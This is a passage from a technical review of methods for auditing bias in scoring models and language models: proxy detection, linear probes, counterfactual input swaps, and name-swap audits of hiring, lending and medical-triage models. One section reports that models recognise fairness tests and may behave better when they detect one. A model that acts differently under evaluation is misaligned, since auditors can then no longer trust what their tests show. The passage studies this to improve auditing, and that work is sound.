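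Mixing the groups in this way should make them look more alike, and by itself would have cut the gap between Black and White voters' monthly premiums from $2.66 to $1.71. The gap measured with estimated race was instead $3.42, because the errors and the premiums both depended on the racial and economic make-up of the ZIP code. This shared dependence more than offset the effect of the mixing. An auditor therefore cannot treat a gap based on estimated race as a lower limit on the true gap. *ℓBISG* recommends using each person's race probabilities directly, since assigning people to a single group can add bias.

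Estimating membership also makes proxies harder to find. In Sharma's example, the group is half the population, and the estimate is 0.9 for every true member and 0.1 for everyone else. A region where 95 per cent of people are members then appears to be 86 per cent members (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1), so the test misses it at B = 19. Lowering the threshold to 86 per cent corrects this, provided the estimate's errors are unrelated to the feature being tested. They are related when the feature is ZIP code and the estimate comes from surname and address. The invented lender would have the same problem with its district, because it would partly be comparing the district with itself.

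### Separating proxies from other faults in the data

Strong proxies do more harm when the labels are wrong, so a tester also needs to check the labels. In July 2025, Ceccon and colleagues proposed separate measures for proxies, underrepresentation and biased labels. They measure proxies by the AUC for predicting the protected attribute. For underrepresentation, they subtract the disadvantaged group's share of the data from the advantaged group's. For biased labels, they compare how well a model separates positive from negative cases in each group, because false labels should make the cases harder to separate in the group they affect.

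To check the measures, the researchers deliberately introduced faults into seven datasets. They removed members of the disadvantaged group, falsified some of that group's labels, or added a feature made from the protected attribute plus noise. Each measure rose as its corresponding fault increased and stayed roughly level under the other two, except on Compas, a dataset about reoffending, where the label measure barely changed however many labels were false.

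The researchers call the three numbers together a Data Bias Profile. The profile of Adult, with marital status as the protected attribute, showed strong proxies and considerable label bias, and removing the feature most correlated with marital status made the model much fairer. Folktables had weak proxies, and the same step made almost no difference. The profile is useful for comparing datasets, but it has no thresholds for how much bias is too much. The researchers also admit that it may be impossible to tell distorted labels from a real difference between groups, so a high label score on the invented lender's old loans would not show whether loan officers had been prejudiced.

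### Probing a language model

A résumé or letter has no columns to test one by one, but a language model converts its text into long lists of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as the writer's group, from those numbers. Researchers often take a high probe score as a sign that the model is biased and a low score as a sign that it isn't.

Neither conclusion is safe. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, suppose that a share α of texts contain a marker of the group, such as "man" or "woman", and that the rest are neutral. Take one text at random from each group. If either contains a clear marker, the best probe ranks the two correctly, and if neither does, it can only guess. The chance that neither does is (1 − α)², so the highest possible AUC is

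1 − (1 − α)²/2.

If only explicit markers reveal group membership, the highest expected AUC is 1 when every text has a marker and 0.755 when 30 per cent of the texts in each group do. Hai and Li tested six models on gender, race, religion and age. With a marker in every sentence, the AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. The same models had AUCs between 0.67 and 0.73 on a different set of 300 test sentences, 30 per cent of which had markers.

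The theory also gives a detection floor, the smallest effect that a test can reliably detect. With 300 texts, even the best probe has only about a 50 per cent chance of detecting markers that appear in 5 or 6 per cent of them. Hai and Li say that auditors should report a null result below this floor as an underpowered test, not an unbiased model. More texts lower the floor, but a more complex probe does not, because neutral texts contain nothing to detect. On the real models, the more complex probes usually did slightly worse than the linear ones.

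Linear probes can also fail when representations lie on a curved surface, because two groups can be far apart along the surface but close in a straight line, which is the only distance a linear probe uses. Hai and Li confirmed this on artificial data, but could measure curvature only roughly in language models. Their models were also small by current standards, the largest being Qwen2.5-7B. Real texts are also rarely as neutral as the theory assumes. In sentences that mentioned no gender, a probe trained on gender markers could partly tell stereotypically male occupations from stereotypically female ones, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.87.

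High probe scores also need a comparison. Earlier probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and social status from Llama-2-Chat's internal representations with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained an ordinary classifier on short strings from the same conversations and got 92 to 98 per cent. The conversations were role-plays meant to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy is weak evidence of what the model had inferred for itself. Garg recommends that every probe score be reported alongside how well simple features of the text predict the attribute. For measuring capacity alone, it may be better to test the text directly, since a model's representation of a text cannot contain more information about the writer than the text does.

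### Capacity without use

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe can read information that later stages of the model may never use to produce its output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that removing internal features that both a probe and the model relied on changed the output much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

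Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, measured capacity and use on the same résumés. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. The versions had no names, listed English as the only language, and differed only in a closing section on community work, activities and interests. In 30 versions of each résumé, this section suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background through explicit, moderate or faint cues, and the remaining version had no cues.

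Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then guessed each candidate's background, with "cannot determine" as an option. They were right 75.7 per cent of the time overall. With explicit cues, every model was always right. With faint cues, accuracy ranged from 8.6 per cent for the weakest model to 69 per cent for the strongest, so a test that used only explicit cues would have missed the differences between models. A model can still infer a candidate's background from a résumé after names and language fields are removed.

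The models made almost no use of it. When they scored the résumés against a job description, the scores of minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. Most models also shortlisted every candidate, but that is weaker evidence because all the résumés met every mandatory requirement, so hardly any candidates were close enough to rejection for a small bias to change the decision.

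Chen and Xiao also asked the models to choose between pairs of the same résumés, and found apparent discrimination only when ties were not allowed. Without ties, the ratio of selection rates against an Anglo candidate was 0.39, which seemed to show severe discrimination. But the models overwhelmingly picked whichever résumé came first. They also favoured a completed closing section over a missing one, especially when the section gave no hint of background. With ties allowed, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94 per cent of the time. A tie option could hide a slight preference, but the separate scores suggest that any such preference was very small.

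## Changing one input and comparing the outputs

Finding out whether a model uses a feature means running the model. When the model takes rows of a table, a perturbation test has five steps:

1. Choose the factor to change and the values to compare, such as N = 1 and N = 0.
2. Take a sample of records and make two copies of each that differ only in that factor. These are the counterfactual pairs.
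3. Run the model on both copies.
4. Summarise the differences, either as the average change in the score (the mean difference) or as the share of pairs whose decision changes (the flip rate).
5. Calculate an interval around the result, because another sample would have given a slightly different one.

For a flip rate p measured on r randomly chosen pairs, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/r). A flip rate of 10 per cent in 500 pairs has a margin of 2.6 percentage points. The formula fails when no pair flips, because it gives a margin of zero however few pairs the tester ran. If the true rate were 0.6 per cent, a test of 500 pairs would still find no flips about one time in twenty, so 0.6 per cent is roughly the lowest rate that a test of this size can reliably detect.

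### What the test estimates

Let f(n, x) be the model's score when the district is n and x is everything else in the file. The mean difference estimates the average of

f(1, x) − f(0, x)

over the applicants whom the sample represents. This is the effect of an input on the model's output, not the effect of a district on repayment. The two copies of a record differ in nothing else, and the tester sets every input, so the test needs no causal graph. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, describe this as an opportunity that software testing offers. A doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient, but a tester can run a loan program twice on the same applicant.

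In the lending example, changing N from 0 to 1 lowers every score by 20, so the mean difference is −20 in any sample. The flip rate depends on the sample, because the decision changes only for people who earn at least 20 and less than 60. If the noise in income follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, about 90 per cent of the lender's applicants fall in that range.

Suppose the tester adds each applicant's group, A, to the files and flips that instead. No score changes, because the formula does not contain A, so the mean difference and the flip rate are zero for any set of applicants.

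### Why a zero for the protected attribute misleads

With the same bell curve, the lender approves 83 per cent of applicants with A = 0 and 21 per cent of those with A = 1. Flipping A does not reveal this gap because the test holds income and district fixed, and the whole gap comes through those two features.

*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025) regards this kind of test as the best way to approximate fairness through unawareness when nobody can see inside a system. A pass shows that the model ignores one column. That is useful if someone might have left the column in by mistake, but the lender already knew it had removed it.

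Galhotra and colleagues call the share of inputs whose output flips the "causal discrimination score", a name that is easy to misread. Someone told that a lender's causal discrimination by race is zero could reasonably conclude that race has no effect on who gets a loan. The researchers avoid this mistake. They describe loan software that considers only income and savings, and so lends to more older people than younger ones without using age. They call this "apparent discrimination", meaning discrimination measured on the kinds of people the software will actually handle. The word "apparent" understates the problem, because real people are refused loans.

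### From random tests to guided search

Galhotra and colleagues automated the test in a tool called Themis. The user lists a program's input fields and the values each can take. Themis draws inputs at random, changes the protected attribute to each of its other values, and counts the inputs for which any of these changes alters the decision. It also compares the groups' approval rates, which can match even when changing the attribute would alter many decisions. For example, a bank could approve 30 per cent of applicants from each of two races, choosing at random from one and picking those with the most savings from the other.

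The researchers ran Themis on 20 systems that predicted income or credit risk, 12 of them designed to avoid discrimination. One decision tree, trained to treat men and women equally, gave them favourable outputs at rates only 0.52 percentage points apart. But changing sex altered its output for 11.27 per cent of inputs, and changing race altered it for 38.40 per cent.

Another system, not trained for fairness, changed its output for 0.05 per cent of inputs when only race changed, and for 98.1 per cent when race and country could both change. As *A Proof System with Causal Labels* warns, a system can pass when two attributes are tested separately but fail when they are tested together. The 98.1 per cent figure is high partly because an input counts if any one of the many combinations of race and country changes its output.

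These scores also describe possible inputs rather than actual people. By default, Themis chooses each feature's value independently, which removes the correlations that make a feature a proxy. It would place the invented lender's two groups in listed districts equally often and give them equal incomes, so even comparing approval rates would show no difference. Galhotra and colleagues let users supply realistic inputs instead, but they did not evaluate that option directly.

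Random tests are also slow to find rare failures. The datasets in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) allow between 9.2 million and 4 quadrillion different inputs. Later tools therefore guide the search. Aequitas, an early one described in *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), samples at random until it finds discriminatory inputs, then looks for more nearby. Some newer tools use a neural network's internal workings to decide which features to alter next, and others use only its outputs.

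Du and Chen improved such searches by first learning a causal graph from the training data. They used the graph to find the ordinary feature most strongly tied to the protected one, such as marital status for age, and had the search keep varied combinations of the two. Adding this step to six existing tools gave better results in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons. In *Latent Imitator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a network trained to generate realistic records. They concentrated on records near the tested model's boundary between yes and no, where a small change is most likely to alter the decision. They report finding, on average, 9.42 times as many discriminatory inputs as six earlier tools.

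Random search cannot prove that a model has no discriminatory pairs, but a solver sometimes can, because it treats the network as a system of equations and inequalities and checks whether any pair satisfies all of them. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, alternated between a solver and random search. On one network trained on Adult, they found 18.6 discriminatory pairs on average, compared with 0.6 for an earlier solver-based tool. They also looked for the people whose scores varied most across 90 combinations of protected attributes, and found a few with 19 clearly different scores. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) describes another tool for finding discriminatory pairs, and gives a small example in which changing one of a network's two inputs from 0 to 6 changes the output.

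Searches for discriminatory inputs concentrate where failures are common, so even a large count is weak evidence of how many applicants a model would treat differently. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) also criticizes these methods for typically reporting that violations exist without measuring the statistical significance of differences between groups. According to *Bita* (2025), broken dependencies and thin documentation have limited the use of fairness-testing tools, and Du and Chen left some out of their comparison because the code would not run.

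All these searches define a failure as two inputs that differ only in protected attributes but get different outputs. Du and Chen use the causal graph to guide their search, but not to decide what counts as a failure. A model without the protected column therefore passes all of these tests, even if it relies on proxies.

### People who do not exist

Changing one feature can produce a record that no real person could have. *FairLay-ML* (2024) gives the example of changing "male" to "female" in a record that still says "husband". The survey *Fairness Testing* (2022) found no guarantee that automatically generated test inputs are realistic, and cites a loan to a ten-year-old as an unrealistic case.

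How often this happens depends on the data. In *TabChange*, Dahal and Kacker (2026) extracted rules from each of several datasets and checked whether altered records still obeyed them. In COMPAS, almost every record still obeyed the rules after race or sex was changed. In an artificial dataset built with strong dependencies, nearly every altered record broke a rule. In a German credit dataset, only 43 per cent of records obeyed the rules after age was changed and 45 per cent after sex was changed. Checking the features in pairs did not reveal this problem, because neither attribute was strongly related to any other single feature. Some of the rules may be accidents of the sample, though, since the dataset has only 1,000 records.

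Unrealistic records can make a test misleading because training doesn't constrain how a model scores them. Suppose nobody in a listed district has ever earned more than 80. Two models could give every past applicant the same score, while one subtracts 20 points from a person who earns 90 in a listed district and the other adds 20. A tester who moved an applicant earning 90 into a listed district would get opposite results from the two models, and neither result would reflect anything in the training data.

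*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) makes this objection to permutation importance, a related method that shuffles one column among all the records and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that shuffled data can contain retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* proves that a feature's expected importance in an ordinary linear regression depends only on its weight and how much it varies. Impossible combinations therefore do no harm in that case, but there is no such guarantee for more flexible models.

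*Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that unrealistic records can make its own tool overstate discrimination, and suggests adding rules, for example that people below a certain age are not married. But Galhotra and colleagues warn that testing only real-world inputs can hide discrimination, and Du and Chen refuse to impose rules on the protected attribute because such rules can themselves be unfair. A model's behaviour towards retired children can be ignored, but its behaviour towards very young graduates is worth testing because such people are possible and the training data contain so few of them.

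### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have had the same argument over Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. To compute them, the analyst reveals a person's features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one shifts the expected output. Features not yet revealed need stand-in values, which the interventional version draws from everyone in the data and the observational version draws only from people who share the values already revealed.

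Suppose an analyst applies both versions to the invented lender, includes A among the features and reveals it first. The mean score of all applicants is 52.5. After the analyst reveals that A = 1, the expected score stays at 52.5 under the interventional version, because the stand-in incomes and districts are still drawn from all applicants. Under the observational version, it falls to 44, the mean score of applicants with A = 1.

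*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) call the interventional version "true to the model" because it credits only features that the model uses. They call the observational version "true to the data" because it accounts for the correlations among features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general and that the choice depends on the application.

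The interventional version is better suited to finding proxy use, because the observational version attributes to A an effect that comes through income and district, and does not by itself show how much comes through each. But the interventional version combines values from different people's files, so it can produce profiles that no real person could have, just as changing a single input can.

### Changing features together

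One way to avoid creating records that describe impossible people is to change a single feature but limit how much it changes. Borgonovo and colleagues predict the feature from all the others and shuffle only the part that the prediction misses. They prove that if the correlations have a certain standard form, the new records follow the same distribution as the originals. But if the other features predict a feature perfectly, there is nothing left to shuffle, so that feature gets no importance even if the model relies on it heavily. This is a serious drawback when several columns contain the same information about a group.

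The alternative is to change related features together. In some of its tests, *Fairness Invariants* (2026) flips the protected attribute and updates the attributes that depend on it. Dahal and Kacker flip the attribute alone when it is weakly related to the others. When the relationship is strong, they train a neural network to remove information about the attribute from a record and then rebuild the record with the new value. After they changed people's sex in the Adult dataset this way, 99.8 per cent of the records still satisfied the rules.

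A realistic record can still be the wrong comparison. In the lending example, people outside the listed districts earn 6 more on average, so a method that keeps records typical would also raise an applicant's income when it moved them out of a listed district. The score would then rise by 23 points instead of 20. The extra 3 points would come from the income gap, which changing only the district leaves out.

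Changing A raises a similar problem, because the district should change with it only if group membership influences where people live. The tester cannot determine that from the lender's files, so they need a causal graph that specifies which features change with A. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* instead pairs each person with a counterpart in the other group, but someone still has to specify which qualifications in the two groups correspond.

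Dahal and Kacker avoid causal graphs because algorithms that learn them from data make mistakes, and experts have to check the results. In the graph Du and Chen learned from the Adult dataset, for example, age influences marital status, which in turn influences gender, even though marriage does not determine anyone's gender. Yet their algorithm was the most stable of the three they compared, with graphs from resampled data differing by only 1.6 arrows on average, so a stable algorithm can still make the same mistake repeatedly. This mistake may do little harm if the graph only guides a search, but it would matter if the graph were used to decide which features to change.

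A tester doesn't always need a theory of society to decide which inputs to change together. Suppose the lender recorded the applicant's district twice, once from their address and once from their landline number, and subtracted 20 points if either district was on the list. If both were on the list, changing only one would not change the score, and the tester might conclude that the model ignored the district. Changing both to unlisted districts would reveal the penalty. To avoid this error, the tester only needs to know that both columns record the district.

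### Are input swaps causal evidence of bias?

*The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) recommends swapping proxies such as names and zip codes and checking whether the output changes. It says this test gives "direct, causal evidence of biased mechanisms" and proves that proxies contribute to biased decisions.

Comparing the outputs gives causal evidence, in the sense that changing the input changes the output. If the lender's tester swaps only the district and the score moves by 20 points, no hidden difference between applicants can explain the change, because both scores are for the same applicant.

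The swap does not show whether the effect is biased. The district might predict repayment because a large employer closed or only because it reveals the group, and the swap would produce the same 20-point difference in both cases. Maghool and Ceravolo look for outputs that change "unjustifiably", so the tester must already have a view on what would justify a change. A swap also does not reveal how the model works internally, because programs that work differently can give identical outputs.

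To show that a proxy contributes to a difference between groups, the tester also needs to know who belongs to each group and how the feature is distributed across the groups. If listed districts were equally common in both groups, the swap would still move every score by 20 points, but the district would add nothing to the gap between the groups' mean scores.

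## Counterfactual tests of language models

To test whether race or sex affects a language model's output, a tester must express race or sex in text. Economists had already used names to do this when testing human employers. In a correspondence study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés, some under names such as Emily and Greg and others under names such as Lakisha and Jamal. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that the distinctively White names drew 50 per cent more callbacks, about 3.2 percentage points above the 6.5 per cent rate for the distinctively Black names. In 2022 Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the design with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

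Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on counterfactual pairs, using about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. An employer who received the same résumé under two names might notice, but a model can be shown both because it keeps no memory between separate requests. For each advertisement, the researchers built four pairs of candidates who differed only in first and last name, 24,024 pairs in all. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each candidate. Only pairs with two different answers provide evidence of a gap. If b pairs have a "yes" for the White name alone and c pairs have a "yes" for the Black name alone, the flip rate among n pairs is (b + c)/n and the gap is (b − c)/n.

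| Model | White name only (b) | Black name only (c) | Flip rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 |

GPT-oss-120b changed its answer twice as often as GPT-3.5-turbo, but its changes favoured each name almost equally often. Gemma-4-31B changed its answer least often, yet nearly two thirds of its changes favoured the Black name. The flip rate alone is therefore a poor guide to which group a model disadvantages.

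GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured White names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are not statistically significant after correction for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the other twelve models tested for this favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal across generations and suggest that changes in how developers train models to behave well may explain it. But one old model is weak evidence about a generation, and GPT-3.5-turbo was also unusual because its answer was yes for 91 per cent of candidates, compared with 13 to 78 per cent for the others. There is firmer evidence that none of the 13 later models, from eight developers, clearly favoured White names.

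### What a cue carries besides the group

A name can suggest a person's age, class and region as well as their race, and each name has its own associations. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked models to rate patients' pain from 0 to 10, using two names for each combination of race and sex. Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's, but nearly all of the difference came from the name Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings were 0.13 points higher than those for Greg Baker and only 0.01 points higher than those for the other White man, Todd Walsh. These differences are tiny and the researchers did not test them formally, but a tester who had used only Greg Baker could have mistaken the effect of one name for racial bias.

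Names differ in spelling as well as in the group they suggest. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, studied a search model that scores how well a document matches a query. Swapping names moved the score by 11.4 per cent on average, edits with invented strings moved it by 13.7 per cent, and changes to numerals moved it by 1.5 per cent. There were only five swap pairs of each kind, and the edits were not fully matched. Still, because the model reacted this strongly to meaningless strings, part of its response to a name may come from the letters rather than the group the name suggests.

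A control group of equally unusual names with no particular social meaning can help separate the effect of a name's status from the effect of its rarity. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared ten Chilean surnames associated with the elite, ten common ones and ten rare ones. Eight models divided 100 points between outcomes such as more and less prestigious universities. All eight gave the elite surnames more high-status points than the rare ones, so rarity alone does not explain the association. The same models then scored applicants for jobs, academic places, fellowships and legal aid. In five of the eight, the difference in scores between applicants with elite and common surnames was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, a limit set in advance. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, 62 points, but almost no difference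 in its decisions. Chen and Xiao's résumé tests similarly found that models detected a cue but that it had little effect on their decisions.

Pronouns and explicit labels such as "a Black woman" are less ambiguous, but changing them can make a plausible case impossible, so testers of medical models usually leave out conditions such as ovarian cancer. Labels also make the test's purpose easier to guess. Young and Matthews suggest that a model trained to be careful about race may answer guardedly when race is stated and differently when it is only implied.

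Much of that worry comes from work on dialect. In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models made covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect alone. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) summarises the lesson by saying that models respond more kindly when a text mentions a group explicitly than when it signals the group indirectly. Dialect is a broad cue, though, because it changes grammar and spelling throughout a text, and readers may also take it as a sign of region, schooling or informality.

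Later work supports the point that cues are not interchangeable. Young and Matthews cite Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on models' responses. The size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. Young and Matthews expected names to reveal a bias against Black and Hispanic patients that labels would hide, but they did not find such a bias. However, a name is a much weaker signal than a whole text in dialect. Hofmann and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, and the large hiring and medical audits of 2026 used names and labels, so these studies do not show whether current models still respond to dialect in this way.

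### Comparing a swap with a harmless edit

Suppose the invented lender starts using a language model to approve or refuse applicants based on their letters. A tester swaps the names in 500 letters, and 10 per cent of the decisions change. But rewording a sentence in each letter might have changed just as many.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every swap in a text is a compound treatment, because it changes both the attribute and the wording that expresses it. Causal inference usually assumes that all versions of a treatment have the same effect, but different wordings of the same attribute often affect a language model differently.

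One study used 919 medical exam questions from MedQA, each describing a patient whose sex should not affect the diagnosis. Swapping the gendered words changed a small DeepSeek model's answer in 14.9 per cent of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. A larger model changed its answer less often, in 7.4 per cent of cases after the swap and 6.0 per cent after the paraphrase, but the difference was statistically detectable. The patient's sex therefore probably did affect the larger model's answers, but in far fewer than 7.4 per cent of cases.

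A paraphrase used as a baseline should change about as much text as the swap it is compared with. When paraphrases changed 5 per cent of the tokens (the word fragments a model reads), Llama-3.1-8B changed 6 per cent of its answers about whether patients could look after themselves at home. When paraphrases changed 60 per cent of the tokens, it changed 14 per cent of its answers. Comparing a swap that changes a few words with a paraphrase that changes many could therefore make a biased model appear unbiased.

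Running the same prompt several times gives another baseline, because models often choose their words partly at random, but it is a weaker check than comparing against a paraphrase. In one set of 24 comparisons from Yang and colleagues, 14 edits changed the output more than repetition did, but 12 of those 14 did not change it significantly more than a paraphrase did.

### Why probabilities work better than flips

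For each case, Yang and colleagues compare three versions of the text: the original p, the swapped version p′ and the paraphrase p″. They measure how far the model's answer probabilities move each time and subtract:

Δ = d(p, p′) − d(p, p″).

Here d is a distance between two sets of probabilities, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets are identical and at most 1. A paired t-test then checks whether the average Δ is above zero. Each case serves as its own control, so differences between easy and hard cases do not add noise to the result.

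A flip rate omits most of this information. If the lender's model's confidence in an approval falls from 95 to 85 per cent, the decision stays the same, but a much smaller fall from 51 to 49 per cent flips it. In simulations with effects of known size, Yang and colleagues found that tests on probabilities detected moderate effects reliably, while tests on flip rates rarely had a detection rate above their false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent. But testers need access to the model's probabilities, which some companies do not provide.

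The researchers then returned to MedPerturb, a set of 100 medical cases. Its creators had reported that changes in gender and writing style influenced models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues ran 120 tests, covering two Llama models, three yes-or-no questions, four kinds of edit and five measures. Only five results remained significant after correction. All five involved the smaller model and edits that added colourful language, such as exclamations, and none involved gender. With 100 cases and a strict correction, the tests could have missed small effects. Paraphrases can also change a text's meaning slightly, which raises the baseline that an edit's effect must exceed.

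Comparing only the size of changes can hide a consistent bias. Suppose giving a letter a name typical of group A = 1 always lowers its score by 2 points, while a paraphrase raises half of the scores by 2 and lowers the other half by 2. The changes are equally large, but only the name puts a group at a disadvantage. A tester who suspects a particular bias should also measure the direction of the changes.

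Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for the profession of each person in 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. Changing the person's gender from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.49, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 38 per cent. Few probabilities were that close to 50 per cent, so swapping the gender changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing the biography did. A tester who counted only changed answers might have called the model unbiased, although its bias was clear and consistent.

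### A hiring, lending and triage audit with built-in controls

Vohra and Ravikiran wanted to know why audits of the same kinds of model produce opposite results. Lukk (2026) had suggested that the results depend on the format of the question. Models allocating charitable aid favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some minority applicants when they ranked requests side by side.

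Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and paired every profile with 40 names. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked applications in groups of four. To disguise the purpose of some rankings, they mixed strong and weak applications and rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position.

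The 36 planned comparisons covered four groups, three formats and three fields. None was significant after correction, and the reversal did not appear. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than White names, about half the advantage Lukk reported. This difference is too weak to support a conclusion on its own, but it is in the same direction as most of Gao and colleagues' results for recent models.

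How much this null result rules out depends on the detection floor, the effect size that a test would detect four times out of five. It is usually set at 2.8 times the standard error. The floor was 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage, so both tests could have missed a penalty of 0.067 places, the largest ranking penalty in Lukk's study. For hiring, the researchers collected 3,000 more rankings after seeing their first results and could then rule out an average penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 places.

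They also planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to check that their analysis could find them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated smaller ones, of 0.10 and 0.05, as 0.08 and 0.03, with intervals that included zero. The analysis can therefore find large disparities, but these tests don't show that it reliably finds ones as small as those in dispute.

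### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a bias test might behave better than it would in use. Lukk had found disparities several times larger when the comparison was disguised. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore showed each model one of its earlier requests and asked its purpose. When given a list of possible answers, the models always identified the obvious comparisons, in which four identical applications carried names from four racial groups, as fairness tests. But they also chose that answer for 74 per cent of disguised rankings that contained no comparison between groups. When they answered in their own words, without a list to suggest the idea, they described 89 per cent of the obvious comparisons as tests of fairness or bias, and only 2 per cent of the disguised ones.

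In the obvious comparisons, the models rated the applications as tied every time, even when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The ties are therefore not evidence that the models were hiding a preference. The instructions allowed ties, so a tie was a reasonable answer to four otherwise identical applications. Because such comparisons cannot reveal even a strong preference, only the disguised rankings were informative.

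Being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 places, about twice the largest difference between demographic groups. The data are too noisy to establish that the effect of order is larger, though. If a tester always lists the White candidate first, the model's preference for the first application will look like racial bias.

One of the researchers' own checks produced another false alarm. When they reworded the rating instructions, Black names appeared to lower hiring ratings by 0.32 points, but the check had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points. Correspondence studies are designed to prevent this error, but it can recur whenever a tester runs only part of a balanced design.

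### Two medical audits that seem to disagree

In their November 2026 audit of pain management, Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models. They wrote six cases themselves and took 50 from Q-Pain, a collection by a clinical expert. They made versions of each case for patients of four races and both sexes, indicating race and sex with either a label or a name. The models rated the patient's pain and decided on treatment, including whether to give an opioid.

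None of 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction across the whole study. Six were significant with correction only within each model and setting, and in all six the models gave Black patients higher pain ratings or more opioids. For the 50 Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were reliably smaller than a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. Changing the patient's identity altered an answer only slightly more often than asking the same question again did.

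The evidence on opioids is weaker. With only six cases, the first part of the study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. On the Q-Pain cases, models could still have differed by more than 5 points in how often they offered an opioid in 68 of 238 comparisons. Many models also offered an opioid to nearly every White man, which left little room for another group to be offered one more often.

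Young and Matthews (2026) found a more worrying result for emergency triage in *EQUITRIAGE*. They built 9,346 pairs of cases from the records of a Boston hospital, changing each patient's sex and first name. Five models rated how urgently each patient needed care, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Depending on the model, between 9.9 and 43.8 per cent of the ratings changed. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed 12.0 per cent. It rated the woman as less urgent in about 8 per cent of all pairs and the man in about 4 per cent, a ratio of 2.15. For chest pain, the woman was rated as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10.

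The flip rates probably overstate the models' sensitivity to patient demographics, because much of the flipping seems to be random variation between runs. When Young and Matthews replaced the patient names given to DeepSeek with others from the same sex and race, 9.9 per cent of its ratings changed, nearly as many as when they changed sex too. In another condition they removed name, age and sex, which should have made the two versions of each case identical, but DeepSeek's ratings still differed in 11.9 per cent of pairs and Nemotron-3-Super's in 63.5 per cent. They measured variation between runs directly only for Gemini-3-Flash, where it was 0.4 per cent.

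DeepSeek-V3.1 probably treated women as less urgent, even though most of its changed ratings may have had nothing to do with sex. Women got the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as men when sex and name changed together, and 1.57 times as often when only sex changed. Random variation should not favour one side so consistently. When only the name changed, or when the prompt left out name, age and sex, women and men got the less urgent rating about equally often.

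The two audits therefore conflict less than they appear to. One counted changed ratings, while the other tested average differences against a White man and corrected for multiple comparisons. They also covered different tasks and models. The pain audit used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rather than V3.1. The net disadvantage for women in DeepSeek's triage ratings was about 4 percentage points, which is easy to detect with 9,346 pairs. Many of the pain audit's comparisons of opioid offers, with 50 cases each, could not have ruled out an effect that small, so a model could pass that audit and still have a bias like the one in triage.

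### Testing preference models for jargon, length and flattery

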